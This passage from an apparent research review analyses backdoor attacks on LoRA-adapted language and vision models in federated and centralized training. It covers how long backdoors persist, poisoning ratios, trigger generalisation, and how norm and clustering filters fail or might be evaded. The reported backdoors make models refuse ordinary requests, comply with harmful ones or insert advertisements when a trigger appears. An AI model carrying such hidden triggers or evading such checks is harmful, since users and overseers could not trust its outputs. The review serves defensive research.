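A server could use a low rank to slow the planting of backdoors and still get rid of old ones faster. Vuillod and colleagues tried this by resetting 1% of the adapter to its starting values every five rounds for the clients to retrain. They chose a new 1% each time, so each part had 500 rounds to recover before its next reset. At rank 2, the patch backdoor from a 200-round attack faded within a few hundred rounds, compared with more than 1,500 without resets. Accuracy on EuroSat changed by less than half a percentage point. Resets also made the other three backdoors fade sooner.

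(The appendix describes resetting 1% of the columns of one factor and of the rows of the other. By the paper's own definition of the factors, there are only two of each at rank 2, so the researchers presumably reset entries along the long dimension.)

The server does not need to know whether there is a backdoor or what its trigger is, but it needs enough honest training after each reset to restore the task without the backdoor. Attackers who are still present can retrain the reset parts too, and Vuillod and colleagues present the method as a complement to defenses against planting. The small loss of accuracy was also measured on an easy task, which the model had mastered within about a dozen rounds. A language model that learns rare facts or a particular style from a few clients might lose more accuracy.

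The success of resets fits the idea that backdoors persist because honest training leaves them in place. But resets don't test this idea cleanly, because they delete part of the backdoor directly as well as making room for new honest training.

### When the backdoor is in the frozen weights

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that LoRA was far worse at removing a backdoor from the language models they studied. In their centralized experiments, an attacker poisoned all the weights of a pretrained model until the ASR exceeded 95%, and someone else then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The following table gives the ASRs after clean training on SST-2, the film-review sentences that several earlier experiments used.

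| Model | Trigger word: full training | Trigger word: LoRA | Trigger sentence: full training | Trigger sentence: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 78% | 99.7% | 68% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 14% | 99.7% | 9% | 87% |
| LLaMA | 34% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The ranks were 8 for BERT and RoBERTa and 16 for LLaMA. Full training did not always help. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the ASR stayed at 98% or more for all three models and both triggers. On a set of customer reviews, it fell substantially for BERT and RoBERTa but stayed at 90% or more for LLaMA. Luong and Chen took the figures for full training and standard LoRA from an earlier study instead of rerunning the experiments.

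They explain LoRA's failure by the size and direction of its changes. The frozen weights W₀ push a triggered input toward the attacker's label, and LoRA can only add its own push on top. For a simplified model with one linear layer, Luong and Chen derive a condition for the correct label to win. The factor s by which LoRA scales its product BA must satisfy

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W₀ and BA, which measure how much each matrix can stretch an input. The number ρ_bd describes how strongly the frozen weights favor the attacker's label. The number ρ_eff describes how strongly the adapter favors the correct one, after subtracting the most that the trigger can take away. If W₀ can stretch inputs 20 times as much as BA, and the two strengths are 0.2 and 0.5, then s must exceed 8. The usual setting in the BERT experiments was 16/8 =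 2. (The proof needs ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. Defining it as the exact strength repairs this.)

In the models measured, LoRA's largest singular values were far below those of the pretrained weights. As a trained LLaMA adapter was enlarged step by step, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. Enlarging the adapter 128-fold also reduced accuracy on clean text. RoRA, a modified method from the same study, trains the adapter to rely less on the frozen weights and rescales it afterwards. It cut the ASR on SST-2 to between 2% and 7% with the trigger word, but with the trigger sentence on CoLA the ASR was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

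Luong and Chen argue that low rank is not the main cause of the failure, but they varied the rank only for RoRA, so their results do not show how much a higher rank would help standard LoRA. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that Vuillod and colleagues tested, gave inconsistent results. With the trigger word on SST-2, it left an ASR of 43% on BERT but 99% on LLaMA.

In a LoRA federation, a malicious client's backdoor is instead in the adapter. Honest clients train those same parameters, so they can overwrite the backdoor directly, without having to counteract frozen weights. Luong and Chen's ASRs near 100% are therefore little evidence of how long an adapter backdoor would last. They would become relevant if a federation merged a finished adapter into the base model and started a new one, because a backdoor in the old adapter would then be in the frozen weights, where further LoRA training could not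 overwrite it.

### Language models with LoRA

A brief search found no study that measures how long a backdoor lasts in a federated language model trained with LoRA, and none that repeats Vuillod and colleagues' comparison of ranks or their resets on such a model. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored, and in their simulations the attackers never leave. Vuillod and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings transfer to language tasks.

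In full-parameter fine-tuning of language models, longer attacks produced longer-lasting backdoors, so attack length probably matters with LoRA too. It is harder to predict which attacks would count as short. In Biswas and colleagues' network, the backdoor took about ten rounds to show any effect on the attacker's neighbors. An attack of 10 or 20 rounds might therefore end before the backdoor is fully planted, in which case models with lower-rank adapters would probably forget it sooner.

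The honest clients' data could matter more for text than for images. If *Chameleon*'s account carries over to text, a backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests should fade quickly, because nearly every honest client has examples of helpful answers to such requests. Honest clients' updates would do little to correct a backdoor tied to a subject that none of them writes about. Clients' tasks may also change over time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) simulates this in a centralized setting by training a backdoored model first on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems.

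A federated version of that experiment would need at least two attack windows, one short and one long for the model. With only one window, the experiment could show that low-rank adapters shorten a backdoor's life or lengthen it, and either result would be correct for the window tested.

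## Direct comparisons of adapters with full-parameter training

How hard a backdoor is to plant is a separate question from how long it lasts. Most evidence suggests that backdoors are somewhat harder to plant through a low-rank adapter than through full-parameter training. The effect is modest. In one experiment a few more poisoned examples would have cancelled it, and on one recent language model it reversed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from centralized training. In the one federated comparison the attacker is the server, so none of these studies shows how much LoRA helps or hinders a malicious client.

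### A theory of why adapters resist backdoors

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, argue that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less robust to untargeted poisoning. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker uses no trigger and corrupts training examples, for instance by mislabeling them, to make the model less accurate overall.

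Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes the model's output on another. Take a model with a single output f(x), such as a score for how positive a review is. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast that score changes as each weight increases. The kernel is the inner product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If a training step on x′ moves the weights by ε times ∇f(x′), the output on x changes by about ε · K(x, x′), where the kernel K is the dot product of the gradients at x and x′. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two reviews are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The kernel is 4, so a step on the second review with ε = 0.01 raises the first review's score by 0.04. If the second gradient were (−1, 2), the kernel would be zero and the step would not change the first review's score.

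Liang and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions. First, the network is infinitely wide, so the kernel stays almost constant during training and its starting value describes the whole process. Second, the two networks they compare differ in only one layer, which one trains in full and the other trains through LoRA. Third, the adapter's random starting values are small.

At the layer that differs, let z be the vector that enters the layer for input x, and let δ be the gradient of f with respect to the layer's output. Under full training, the gradient for the weight matrix is δzᵀ, so the layer contributes this term to the kernel:

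(δ · δ′) (z · z′)

LoRA trains B and A instead. Because B starts at zero, changing A has no effect at first. Only B has a gradient, δ(Az)ᵀ, and the layer's term becomes

(δ · δ′) (Az · Az′) = (δ · δ′) · zᵀAᵀAz′

This leaves out the constant α/r. Subtracting full training's term from LoRA's gives

(δ · δ′) · zᵀ(AᵀA − I)z′

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The eigenvalues of AᵀA − I, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, show which kernel is larger. If none of them is positive, LoRA's term is never larger than full training's when x and x′ are the same input. (For two different inputs, the difference can have either sign.)

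Liang and colleagues conclude from this that LoRA gives training a simpler geometry, with fewer independent ways for an example to change the model's outputs. They argue that this makes a backdoor harder to learn but leaves the model more vulnerable to general corruption of its training data.

### What survives a check of the argument

The eigenvalues the paper reports for AᵀA − I appear to be those of AᵀA. The matrix A has r rows and k columns, so at least k − r of the eigenvalues of AᵀA are zero. If A's entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and k is much larger than r, the other r eigenvalues are close to kσ². Subtracting I lowers every eigenvalue by 1, so AᵀA − I has k − r eigenvalues of −1 and r eigenvalues close to kσ² − 1.

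For a rank-8 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, with kσ² = 1/3, AᵀA has 4,088 eigenvalues of zero and eight near 0.33, so AᵀA − I has 4,088 eigenvalues of −1 and eight near −0.67. The correction supports the argument, because eigenvalues of zero and above would mean that LoRA enlarges the kernel. The corrected eigenvalues are all negative as long as kσ² is well below 1, which is why the starting values have to be small. PiSSA's starting values need not meet this condition.

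A more serious difficulty is what the size of the kernel means. The paper reads a large value both as a sign that two gradients are similar and as a sign of a large disturbance. The kernel mixes the two, because

K(x, x′) = ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖∇f(x′)‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a kernel of 0.9. Two gradients of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 have a kernel of 2, although they are less similar.

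These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about backdoors, so a smaller kernel could mean more resistance or less. If an input has similar gradients with and without the trigger, training can hardly separate the two versions, which hinders the attacker. But the attacker benefits when a poisoned example disturbs the model strongly.

The attacker needs the model to treat the triggered input x* differently from the clean input x. A step on x* changes the gap between their outputs by about ε times

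K(x*, x*) − K(x, x*)

LoRA does shrink this difference on average. Over the random starting values of A, the average of AᵀA is rσ²I, so for every pair of inputs, the average kernel term at this layer is rσ² times that of full training, or 1/1,536 in the rank-8 example. But the same factor shrinks what the layer learns from honest examples, so at the start of training LoRA resembles full training with a much lower learning rate, which slows the honest task as much as the backdoor.

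Any particular A departs from this average. It reduces the k numbers in z to r mixtures, which changes the cosine between two unrelated inputs by roughly 1/√r, or about 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512. A low rank can therefore blur the difference between some inputs, perhaps including the difference that a trigger makes, but it can also blur distinctions that the honest task needs. Once B has moved away from zero, A trains too and can learn to respond to the trigger.

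The constant α/r complicates what the theory implies about rank, because it multiplies LoRA's kernel by (α/r)². With this constant and a fixed α, doubling the rank halves the average kernel, whereas it would double the kernel if the constant were left out. Kernel size alone therefore gives no reason to expect higher ranks to learn a backdoor faster when α is fixed.

The other two assumptions also matter in practice. LoRA training freezes every matrix without an adapter, which removes those matrices' terms from the kernel. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes as the model learns new internal features, and learning these features may be how the model comes to recognize a trigger.

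At the same learning rate and with small random starting values, a low-rank adapter initially learns more slowly than full training and along fewer directions. The theory doesn't establish that this hinders a backdoor more than it hinders the honest task.

### Liang and colleagues' experiments

Liang and colleagues tested their conclusions in centralized training, where the attacker only poisons the data. They trained BERT-large on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes SST-2 and CoLA, and also tested LLaMA-3.2-3B. The LoRA ranks ranged from 4 to 512. They report that LoRA was more resistant to backdoors than full fine-tuning but less resistant to untargeted poisoning, as their theory predicts. Its resistance to backdoors weakened as the rank increased.

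The size of the advantage is hard to state because the main comparisons appear as graphs, and the text gives neither the attack success rates nor the poison ratios behind them.

Low-rank LoRA and full training also used different learning rates, which is normal because a rate that suits one method may not suit the other. But if a low rank acts partly like a lower learning rate, the choice of rates determines how much of that effect remains in the comparison. As with the lifespan experiments, a cleaner test would have honest training progress at the same speed under both methods.

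Slower learning might explain both halves of the result. A model that learns slowly may finish training before it has fully learned the trigger. When many labels are wrong, it may also finish before it has properly learned the task, because the wrong labels cancel part of the signal from the correct ones. If this explanation is right, longer training should weaken LoRA's resistance.

### How much poison a lower rank offsets

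A more recent study, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), measures the effect of rank, although its rank experiment compares adapters only with one another. In the study's scenario, an attacker trains a backdoored adapter and publishes it for others to download. The adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, texts written to override an application's instructions. The attacker adds injections containing the trigger, labeled "harmless", to 546 clean training examples. The ASR is the share of triggered injections in the test set that get past the filter.

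The table gives the results with 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data.

| Rank | ASR | ASR without poisoned data | Accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 2% | 96% |
| 16 | 100% | 2% | 96% |
| 32 | 100% | 1% | 95% |

The trigger had almost no effect on filters trained without poison, so the attack success rates reflect a planted backdoor. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly depended on rank. Rank 8 was enough for the honest task but not for a reliable backdoor, a selective effect that the kernel argument could not establish.

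The results for ranks 8 and 32 are averages of three runs, and the ASRs at rank 8 ranged only from 52% to 55%. The 100% at rank 16 seems to come from a single run, but three runs with 24 poisoned examples averaged 94%, so a large gap between ranks 8 and 16 is probably real.

More poisoned examples can make up for a lower rank. At rank 16, the average ASR rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 46% with 18, 56% with 19 and 94% with 24. Rank 8 with 25 poisoned examples performed about as well as rank 16 with 18 or 19, so in this experiment the attacker needed six or seven more examples to offset halving the rank.

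Lelle changed only the rank and kept α fixed, so the multiplier α/r was twice as large at rank 8 as at rank 16. According to the kernel calculation, the rank-8 adapter should have learned faster on average, but it learned the backdoor less well. However, the calculation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Lelle used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Training also lasted only 200 steps, fewer than six passes through the data, and a longer run might have raised the ASR at rank 8.

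The base model mattered at least as much as the rank. At rank 16, five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but produced an ASR of 58% on the 7-billion-parameter version. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples produced an ASR of 88% or more in two runs and 30% in a third.

The study's title refers to a different finding about what the adapters learned to recognize. The trigger was a citation of a numbered technical standard. The smaller Qwen model responded 96% of the time to other citations from the same series and 17% of the time to similar citations of other standards. In the two successful Llama runs, the adapters responded instead to the trigger's common opening word. They let through 84% to 90% of the injections that began with that word or a longer word starting with the same letters, and 6% to 10% of the others.

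Two backdoors with the same ASR can therefore differ greatly in how often ordinary text activates them. A comparison of LoRA with full-parameter training would need to test both models on phrases close to the trigger. Otherwise, a backdoor that also responds to similar phrases could look as successful as one that responds only to the exact phrase.

### A malicious server and very large adapters

*When the Aggregator Cheats* compares LoRA with full training in a federation of four clients. The server poisons the model only after the last round, so the experiment measures how readily the finished model learns a backdoor when no later rounds dilute it. The backdoor makes the model add an advertisement to an otherwise ordinary answer.

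In the main attack, the server has to reconstruct the clients' text from their gradients, and LoRA gradients reveal less of that text. A lower ASR under LoRA could therefore be due to worse poisoned examples rather than greater resistance to them. The table gives ASRs from a control experiment that removes this problem by having the server use the clients' real data.

| Questions | LLaMA-3.1-8B: full training | LLaMA-3.1-8B: rank 1024 | Qwen3-8B: full training | Qwen3-8B: rank 1024 |
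|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, first set | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Medical, second set | 95% | 90% | 78% | 95% |
| Mental health | 95% | 95% | 72% | 95% |
| Legal | 95% | 90% | 70% | 80% |

On LLaMA, the backdoor worked about equally well with LoRA and full-parameter training. On Qwen, it worked better with LoRA on three of the four question sets. Each set had 100 questions, so a gap of five points could easily be chance, but gaps of 17 and 23 points are unlikely to be. These results show that LoRA does not always make a backdoor harder to plant.

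The same contrast appeared in the main attack. When the server used GPT-4.1 to reconstruct the text, the average ASR on LLaMA was about 99% under full training and 94% under LoRA. On Qwen it was about 85% under full training and 92% under LoRA.

The paper does not report how often advertisements appeared without the trigger, but it reports another model's scores for bias in the answers, which includes advertising. Higher scores mean less bias. For LLaMA at rank 1024 on the first set of medical questions, the score was 8.4 out of 10 before poisoning. After poisoning, it was 8.2 without the trigger and 4.6 with it. The advertisements therefore seem to have been rare without the trigger.

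A rank of 1024 is very high for an adapter. On a 4096 by 4096 matrix, such an adapter has half as many trainable parameters as the matrix. In both models, the key and value matrices in the attention layers have only 1024 rows, so a rank-1024 adapter can make any change to them. The adapters differed from full training mainly because clients trained them only in the attention layers.

The researchers also tried rank 512, where the adapters have about 5% as many parameters as the model. The table below gives the ASRs for the main attack with GPT-4.1.

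| Model and questions | Full training | Rank 1024 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mental health | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, mental health | 75% | 92% | 95% |

They conclude that a rank of 512 makes the backdoor noticeably harder to plant, especially on LLaMA. They think this is because such adapters have fewer trainable parameters and are difficult to train with FedAvg. The LLaMA results fit this conclusion, but Qwen's results on mental health questions show the opposite.

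Poor training could explain part of the drop on LLaMA. On medical questions, the unpoisoned model's answers scored 7.7 out of 10 under full training, 7.5 at rank 1024 and only 5.9 at rank 512. But on mental health questions, the unpoisoned models scored about 8.4 in all three cases, while the ASR fell from 100% to 72%. There the lower rank hindered the backdoor without hurting the honest task, as in Lelle's experiment. The researchers ran the control with real data only for full training and rank 1024, so the drop may also reflect poorer reconstruction of the clients' text at the lower rank.

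When the server reconstructed data from only 2% of the clients' gradients, the ASRs on LLaMA for two sets of questions were 85% and 100% under full training, but 64% and 82% with LoRA at rank 1024. With 20% of the gradients, all four ASRs were 100%. LoRA can thus hinder a server that lacks data, but a malicious client already has its own data and gains nothing from reconstruction.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* reports that adapters of rank 256 and below were difficult to train in its federation, and treats this as a practical limitation. Its main comparison therefore covers only ranks far above those in the LoRA attacks described earlier. The difficulty is not general, since Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in a federation with rank-4 adapters.

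### Learning the task before the trigger

The idea that limits on training can keep out a backdoor predates these comparisons. Zhu et al. (2022), in *Moderate-Fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied pretrained models fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset. They observed that a model first learns mainly the features of the honest task and only later learns the trigger as well. They called the first stage moderate fitting and tried to keep the model there by reducing its capacity to change, the number of passes through the data, or the learning rate.

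Ordinary LoRA, which restricts the change in each layer separately, did not limit capacity enough to prevent the backdoor. A tighter constraint on the whole model reduced the backdoor.

A LoRA adapter can be a tiny fraction of a model's size and still have ample room for a trigger. BERT-large has 24 layers, and rank-1 adapters on just two of the 1024 by 1024 matrices in each layer have 98,304 trainable parameters in total. In *FedPrompt*, a malicious client planted a backdoor in its own copy of a soft prompt that had about 16,000 parameters.

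The two stages plausibly explain most of the results in this section. A low rank slows learning, so it hinders a backdoor when training stops after the model has learned the task but before it has learned the trigger. Lelle's rank-8 adapters fit this description, with full accuracy on clean prompts but an ASR of 53%. More poisoned examples or longer training would move the model into the second stage at any rank. The two stages don't explain the Qwen3-8B result, where rank-1024 adapters learned the backdoor better than full training did.

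Relying on moderate fitting against a malicious client would also be risky. Zhu et al. assume that the defender controls the training and the attacker only poisons the data, but a malicious client can ignore the prescribed learning rate and take as many steps as it likes. The server can enforce the rank, because it cannot average factors of the wrong size with the others. A low rank might therefore limit what the client can send, but it cannot keep the client's local training in the first stage.

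### Planting compared with persistence

Low adapter ranks made the backdoor harder to plant in the federated vision transformer, but they also made it harder to remove, though only after a long attack. Luong and Chen likewise found that LoRA was poor at removing a backdoor from pretrained weights.

These results are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues fine-tune a clean model on poisoned data, while Luong and Chen fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data. If LoRA's updates are weak, they could be slow both to add a backdoor and to override an existing one.

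The table summarizes only the evidence on planting backdoors. The row for Zhu et al. compares two restricted methods, and the row for Lelle compares ranks.

| Study | Training | Model | Who attacks | What was held equal | Easier to backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Centralized | BERT-large and LLaMA-3.2-3B | Someone who poisons the training data | Base model and task, but not the learning rate | Full training; among adapters, higher ranks |
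| Lelle | Centralized | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | The adapter's producer | All settings except rank, with 25 poisoned examples | Ranks 16 and 32, compared with rank 8 |
| *When the Aggregator Cheats* | Federated, poisoned after the last round | LLaMA-3.1-8B | The server | Base model and clients' data | Full training and rank 1024 about equal; rank 512 harder |
| *When the Aggregator Cheats* | Federated, poisoned after the last round | Qwen3-8B | The server | Base model and clients' data | Rank 1024 on three of four sets of questions; rank 512 mixed |
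| Zhu et al. | Centralized | Pretrained language models | Someone who poisons the training data | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Ordinary LoRA, compared with a tighter whole-model constraint |

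## What norm and similarity checks detect

In ordinary federated learning, the server has no access to clients' text, but it receives their adapters in full and can inspect each one before averaging. Published tests of such checks on LoRA federations disagree widely. One filter caught almost every malicious client, while two others rejected honest clients more often than malicious ones. The results seem to depend heavily on how similar the honest clients' updates are to each other.

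### What each check relies on

A norm limit works only if malicious updates have unusually large norms. It restricts attackers who scale up their updates, as model replacement requires, but does not check the direction of an update.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. For two updates a and b it is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A server can reject updates that have low cosine similarity to the average or to most other updates. This works if training on the backdoor turns an update away from those sent by honest clients.

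Majority clustering groups similar updates and keeps the largest group. It works only if honest clients outnumber the attackers and send similar updates.

Suppose five clients each send an update of three numbers. Two of the clients are malicious and send identical updates. The table gives two versions of the honest updates.

| Client | Honest clients similar | Honest clients different |
|---|---|---|
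| Honest 1 | (1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Honest 2 | (1, −0.1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Honest 3 | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Malicious 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) |

Every update has a norm of about 1, so a norm limit of 1.2 changes nothing in either version. When the honest clients are similar, their updates have cosine similarities of at least 0.98 with each other and around 0.5 with the malicious updates. Clustering separates the three honest updates from the two malicious ones, and the server correctly keeps the honest group.

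When the honest clients differ, their updates have a cosine of 0 with each other. The malicious updates have a cosine of 1 with each other and about 0.7 with the third honest client's update. A server that accepts only a majority of similar updates would accept those three and reject the other two, which are both honest.

The second version is realistic. In the federations on Stack Overflow text and CIFAR-10 images described earlier, honest updates were nearly perpendicular.

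### Measuring the product instead of the factors

In a LoRA federation the server receives the factors B and A, so it is tempting to check each of them separately. But the adapted layer uses only their product, and many pairs of factors have the same product. For any number c other than zero,

(cB)(A/c) = BA

If a rank-1 adapter has the column (3, 4) as B and the row (1, 2, 2) as A, the norms of B and A are 5 and 3, and the norm of BA is 15. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 changes their norms to 50 and 0.3 but leaves BA unchanged. A limit on B's norm set between 5 and 50 would accept the original adapter and reject the rescaled one, even though both have the same effect on the model.

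Factor norms can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose that in a rank-2 adapter, only the first column of B and the first row of A contain nonzero numbers. The product BA is then as large as the factors' norms allow. Moving the same values from A's first row to its second makes the product zero without changing either factor's norm.

The effect of rescaling also depends on the aggregation method. If the server stacks the factors or averages the products, a rescaled adapter has the same effect on the shared model as the original. If it averages the factors separately, the enlarged B also multiplies other clients' A, so rescaling changes the shared model.

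The server can measure the product cheaply, without building the full matrix:

‖BA‖² = trace((BᵀB)(AAᵀ))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both BᵀB and AAᵀ are only r by r. In the rank-1 example, they are the numbers 25 and 9, whose product is 225, the square of 15. For a rank-32 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, computing BᵀB and AAᵀ takes about 8.4 million multiplications, compared with 537 million for forming BA. Adding the squared norms of the updates to all the adapted matrices gives the squared norm of the whole adapter.

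A norm limit should apply to what the client changed in the current round. If the round started from B₀A₀, that change is BA − B₀A₀, which is itself a product of two thin matrices: B and −B₀ side by side, and A on top of A₀. The same formula then works with matrices of size 2r by 2r. The server can also compute the inner product of two clients' adapters, which it needs for their cosine, as

trace((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

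*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful updates to LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 passed separate checks on the low-rank factors. These updates caused degraded and biased text rather than planting a backdoor with a trigger.

The two factors may also differ in how useful they are for detection. In *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on convolutional and recurrent image classifiers with ten clients. B varied so much among both honest and poisoned clients that using it for detection would have caused false alarms, while A varied less. In the run they illustrated, A's five largest singular values made up over 90% of the total, and this share was always lower for the poisoned clients than for the one honest client shown.

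Their detection score divides each singular value of A by the sum of them all, so multiplying A by a constant does not change the score. This avoids the simplest scaling problem, but the score still measures only A, not the product of the two factors. It would be useless under FFA-LoRA, where A never changes. Whether A is equally informative in backdoored language models is an open question.

### Filters that removed the wrong clients

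Chen and colleagues compared their own filter, FedGraph, with FLAME and FreqFed on their LoRA federation, in which four of the ten clients were malicious. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, clips the remaining updates to the median norm and adds random noise. FreqFed treats each client's weights as a signal, extracts the low-frequency components, clusters clients by those components and averages only the largest cluster.

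The table covers the attacks that make LLaMA answer with insults. Each cell gives the share of malicious clients the filter caught, then the share of honest clients it wrongly flagged. The rates for single triggers are rounded.

| Trigger | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8% / 61% | 38% / 42% | 95% / 2% |
| VPI | 31% / 43% | 5% / 61% | 100% / 0% |
| Sleeper | 14% / 51% | 28% / 44% | 93% / 3% |
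| CTBA | 31% / 40% | 1% / 62% | 98% / 2% |
| MTBA | 11% / 53% | 45% / 50% | 93% / 5% |
| Average, as printed | 15.94% / 49.50% | 23.25% / 51.66% | 95.50% / 2.33% |

(FLAME's five detection rates actually average 19.0%, but this does not affect the comparison.)

FLAME and FreqFed wrongly flagged about half of the honest clients but caught far fewer than half of the attackers, which is worse than discarding half the clients at random. At FLAME's reported rates, the server would keep an average of 3.4 attackers and 3.0 honest clients, raising the attacker share of the averaged updates from 40% to about 53%. The average ASR was slightly higher with FLAME (74%) and FreqFed (72%) than with plain FedAvg (68%), though differences this small could be chance.

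Another method, RFA, gives less weight to updates that lie far from the rest, but it left an average ASR of 63%. Clustering the updates after compressing them to a few dimensions left 62%, so the attackers' updates were evidently not the outliers in this federation.

The refusal results are again suspiciously regular. On LLaMA and Qwen, FreqFed's ASR is 0.6 to 1.3 points below FedAvg's for all five triggers. The detection rates for insults do not show this pattern.

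### When attackers agree too much

FedGraph rests on the idea that attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do, because they all train toward the same backdoor. The server computes the cosine between every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

- Degree is the number of clients it is linked to.
- Betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.
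- Closeness measures how near it is to the rest of the network.

Finally, the server clusters these descriptions, requires the main cluster to contain more than half the clients, and gives everyone outside it zero weight.

Two examples in the paper show why this can succeed where clustering the updates fails. In both, the four attackers are all linked to each other. The six honest clients are also all linked to each other in one example, and have no links in the other. Either way, the honest clients have nearly identical descriptions and form the majority. In the earlier example, where the honest clients differ from one another, FedGraph would find three clients with no links and two with one link each, and would correctly reject the two.

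The paper describes honest clients as dispersed and attackers as tightly connected, which therefore fits only one of its examples. In the other, the honest clients have more links than the attackers. FedGraph still depends on an honest majority, but it requires honest clients to have similar positions in the network instead of sending similar updates.

A similarity check could wrongly flag a small group of honest clients whose data is unusually similar. The low false-alarm rate was measured in a federation whose honest clients differed mainly in text length, which is a weak test of that risk.

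FedGraph brought most attack success rates close to zero, but some stayed above the 10% ceiling claimed in the abstract. LLaMA still refused 18% of ordinary instructions containing the VPI trigger. With Sleeper, it complied with 21% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. That gap is larger than in any undefended attack on safety training.

Detection was not reliably easier with fewer attackers. FedGraph detected an average of 85% of malicious clients when there were two, but 65% when there were three. With three Sleeper attackers, it detected only 17%, and the ASR was 34%, slightly above the 31% without a defense. A lone attacker has no other malicious client's update to match, and the detection rate was 30% to 40%. The lone attacker's backdoor was already weak under FedAvg and almost disappeared under FedGraph.

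Chen and colleagues did not test an attack built to defeat FedGraph. They argue that attackers who know the defense face a dilemma, because using fewer clients or less poisoned data makes them harder to detect but weakens the backdoor, while enlarging the updates ruins the model. Their experiments support both claims. But such an attacker might instead train its clients to resemble each other less, without changing the number of clients or the poisoned data. The paper does not report how much of the backdoor would survive this change.

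### Why FreqFed failed in one study and worked in another

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* reports a very different result for FreqFed, which kept the ASR near zero as long as clients with contaminated data were a minority. Krum, which compares each update with its nearest neighbors and uses only the one closest to them, did the same. Both defenses lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points on average. Once affected clients outnumbered clean ones, the ASR rose under every tested defense.

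The abstract's claim that existing defenses are "fundamentally ineffective" holds only when contamination is widespread. But contamination had little effect when one client in ten was affected, so the useful evidence comes from tests with a larger minority of affected clients.

A third defense, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates and then applies a robust averaging rule, such as taking the median of each parameter across updates. With FoundationFL, ASR rose much as it did without any defense. Attackers don't need a majority to shift a median. If three honest clients send −1, 0 and 1, the median is 0, but two attackers who both send 3 move it to 1. This may be why FoundationFL did worse than methods that select whole updates, though the paper does not test this explanation.

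The two studies of FreqFed differ in almost every setting that could matter.

| | Chen and colleagues | *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with poisoned data | Four deliberate attackers among ten | Honest clients, in varying numbers |
| Poison ratio at those clients | 50% | Apparently 10% |
| Update scaling | 1.2 | None |
| Rank | 32 | 4 |
| Data split | Uneven by text length | Identically distributed |
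| Local training per round | Up to 15 steps | One pass through the data |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Rounds | 10 or 20 | 100 |
| FreqFed's result | 23% of attackers caught | ASR near zero while affected clients are a minority |

Scaling is an unlikely cause. Multiplying an update by 1.2 does not change its direction, and a check that also measures distance should detect a longer update more easily. The higher poison ratio should also have made Chen and colleagues' attackers easier to detect.

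Rank also does not convincingly explain why FreqFed did worse than random guessing. On the same matrices, a rank-32 adapter has eight times as many parameters as a rank-4 adapter, which could add noise to the comparison, but noise alone should only push a filter toward random guessing.

The data split is a more plausible explanation for the failure. Honest updates have more in common when data is identically distributed, and poisoned examples are then the main systematic difference between clients. With uneven data, the four attackers may be closer to each other than most honest clients are. If FreqFed accepted those four plus the two nearest honest clients, it would catch 0% of attackers and wrongly flag 67% of honest clients. The actual figures were 1% and 62% for CTBA and 5% and 61% for VPI.

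However, in Yan and colleagues' image experiments, honest updates differed more because of random batches than because of differences in data, so local training may matter as much as the data split here. Chen and colleagues' shared model also performed poorly, with a perplexity of about 459,000 under FreqFed. If honest updates were erratic as a result, they would be hard to group. The tenfold higher learning rate could have contributed to these problems.

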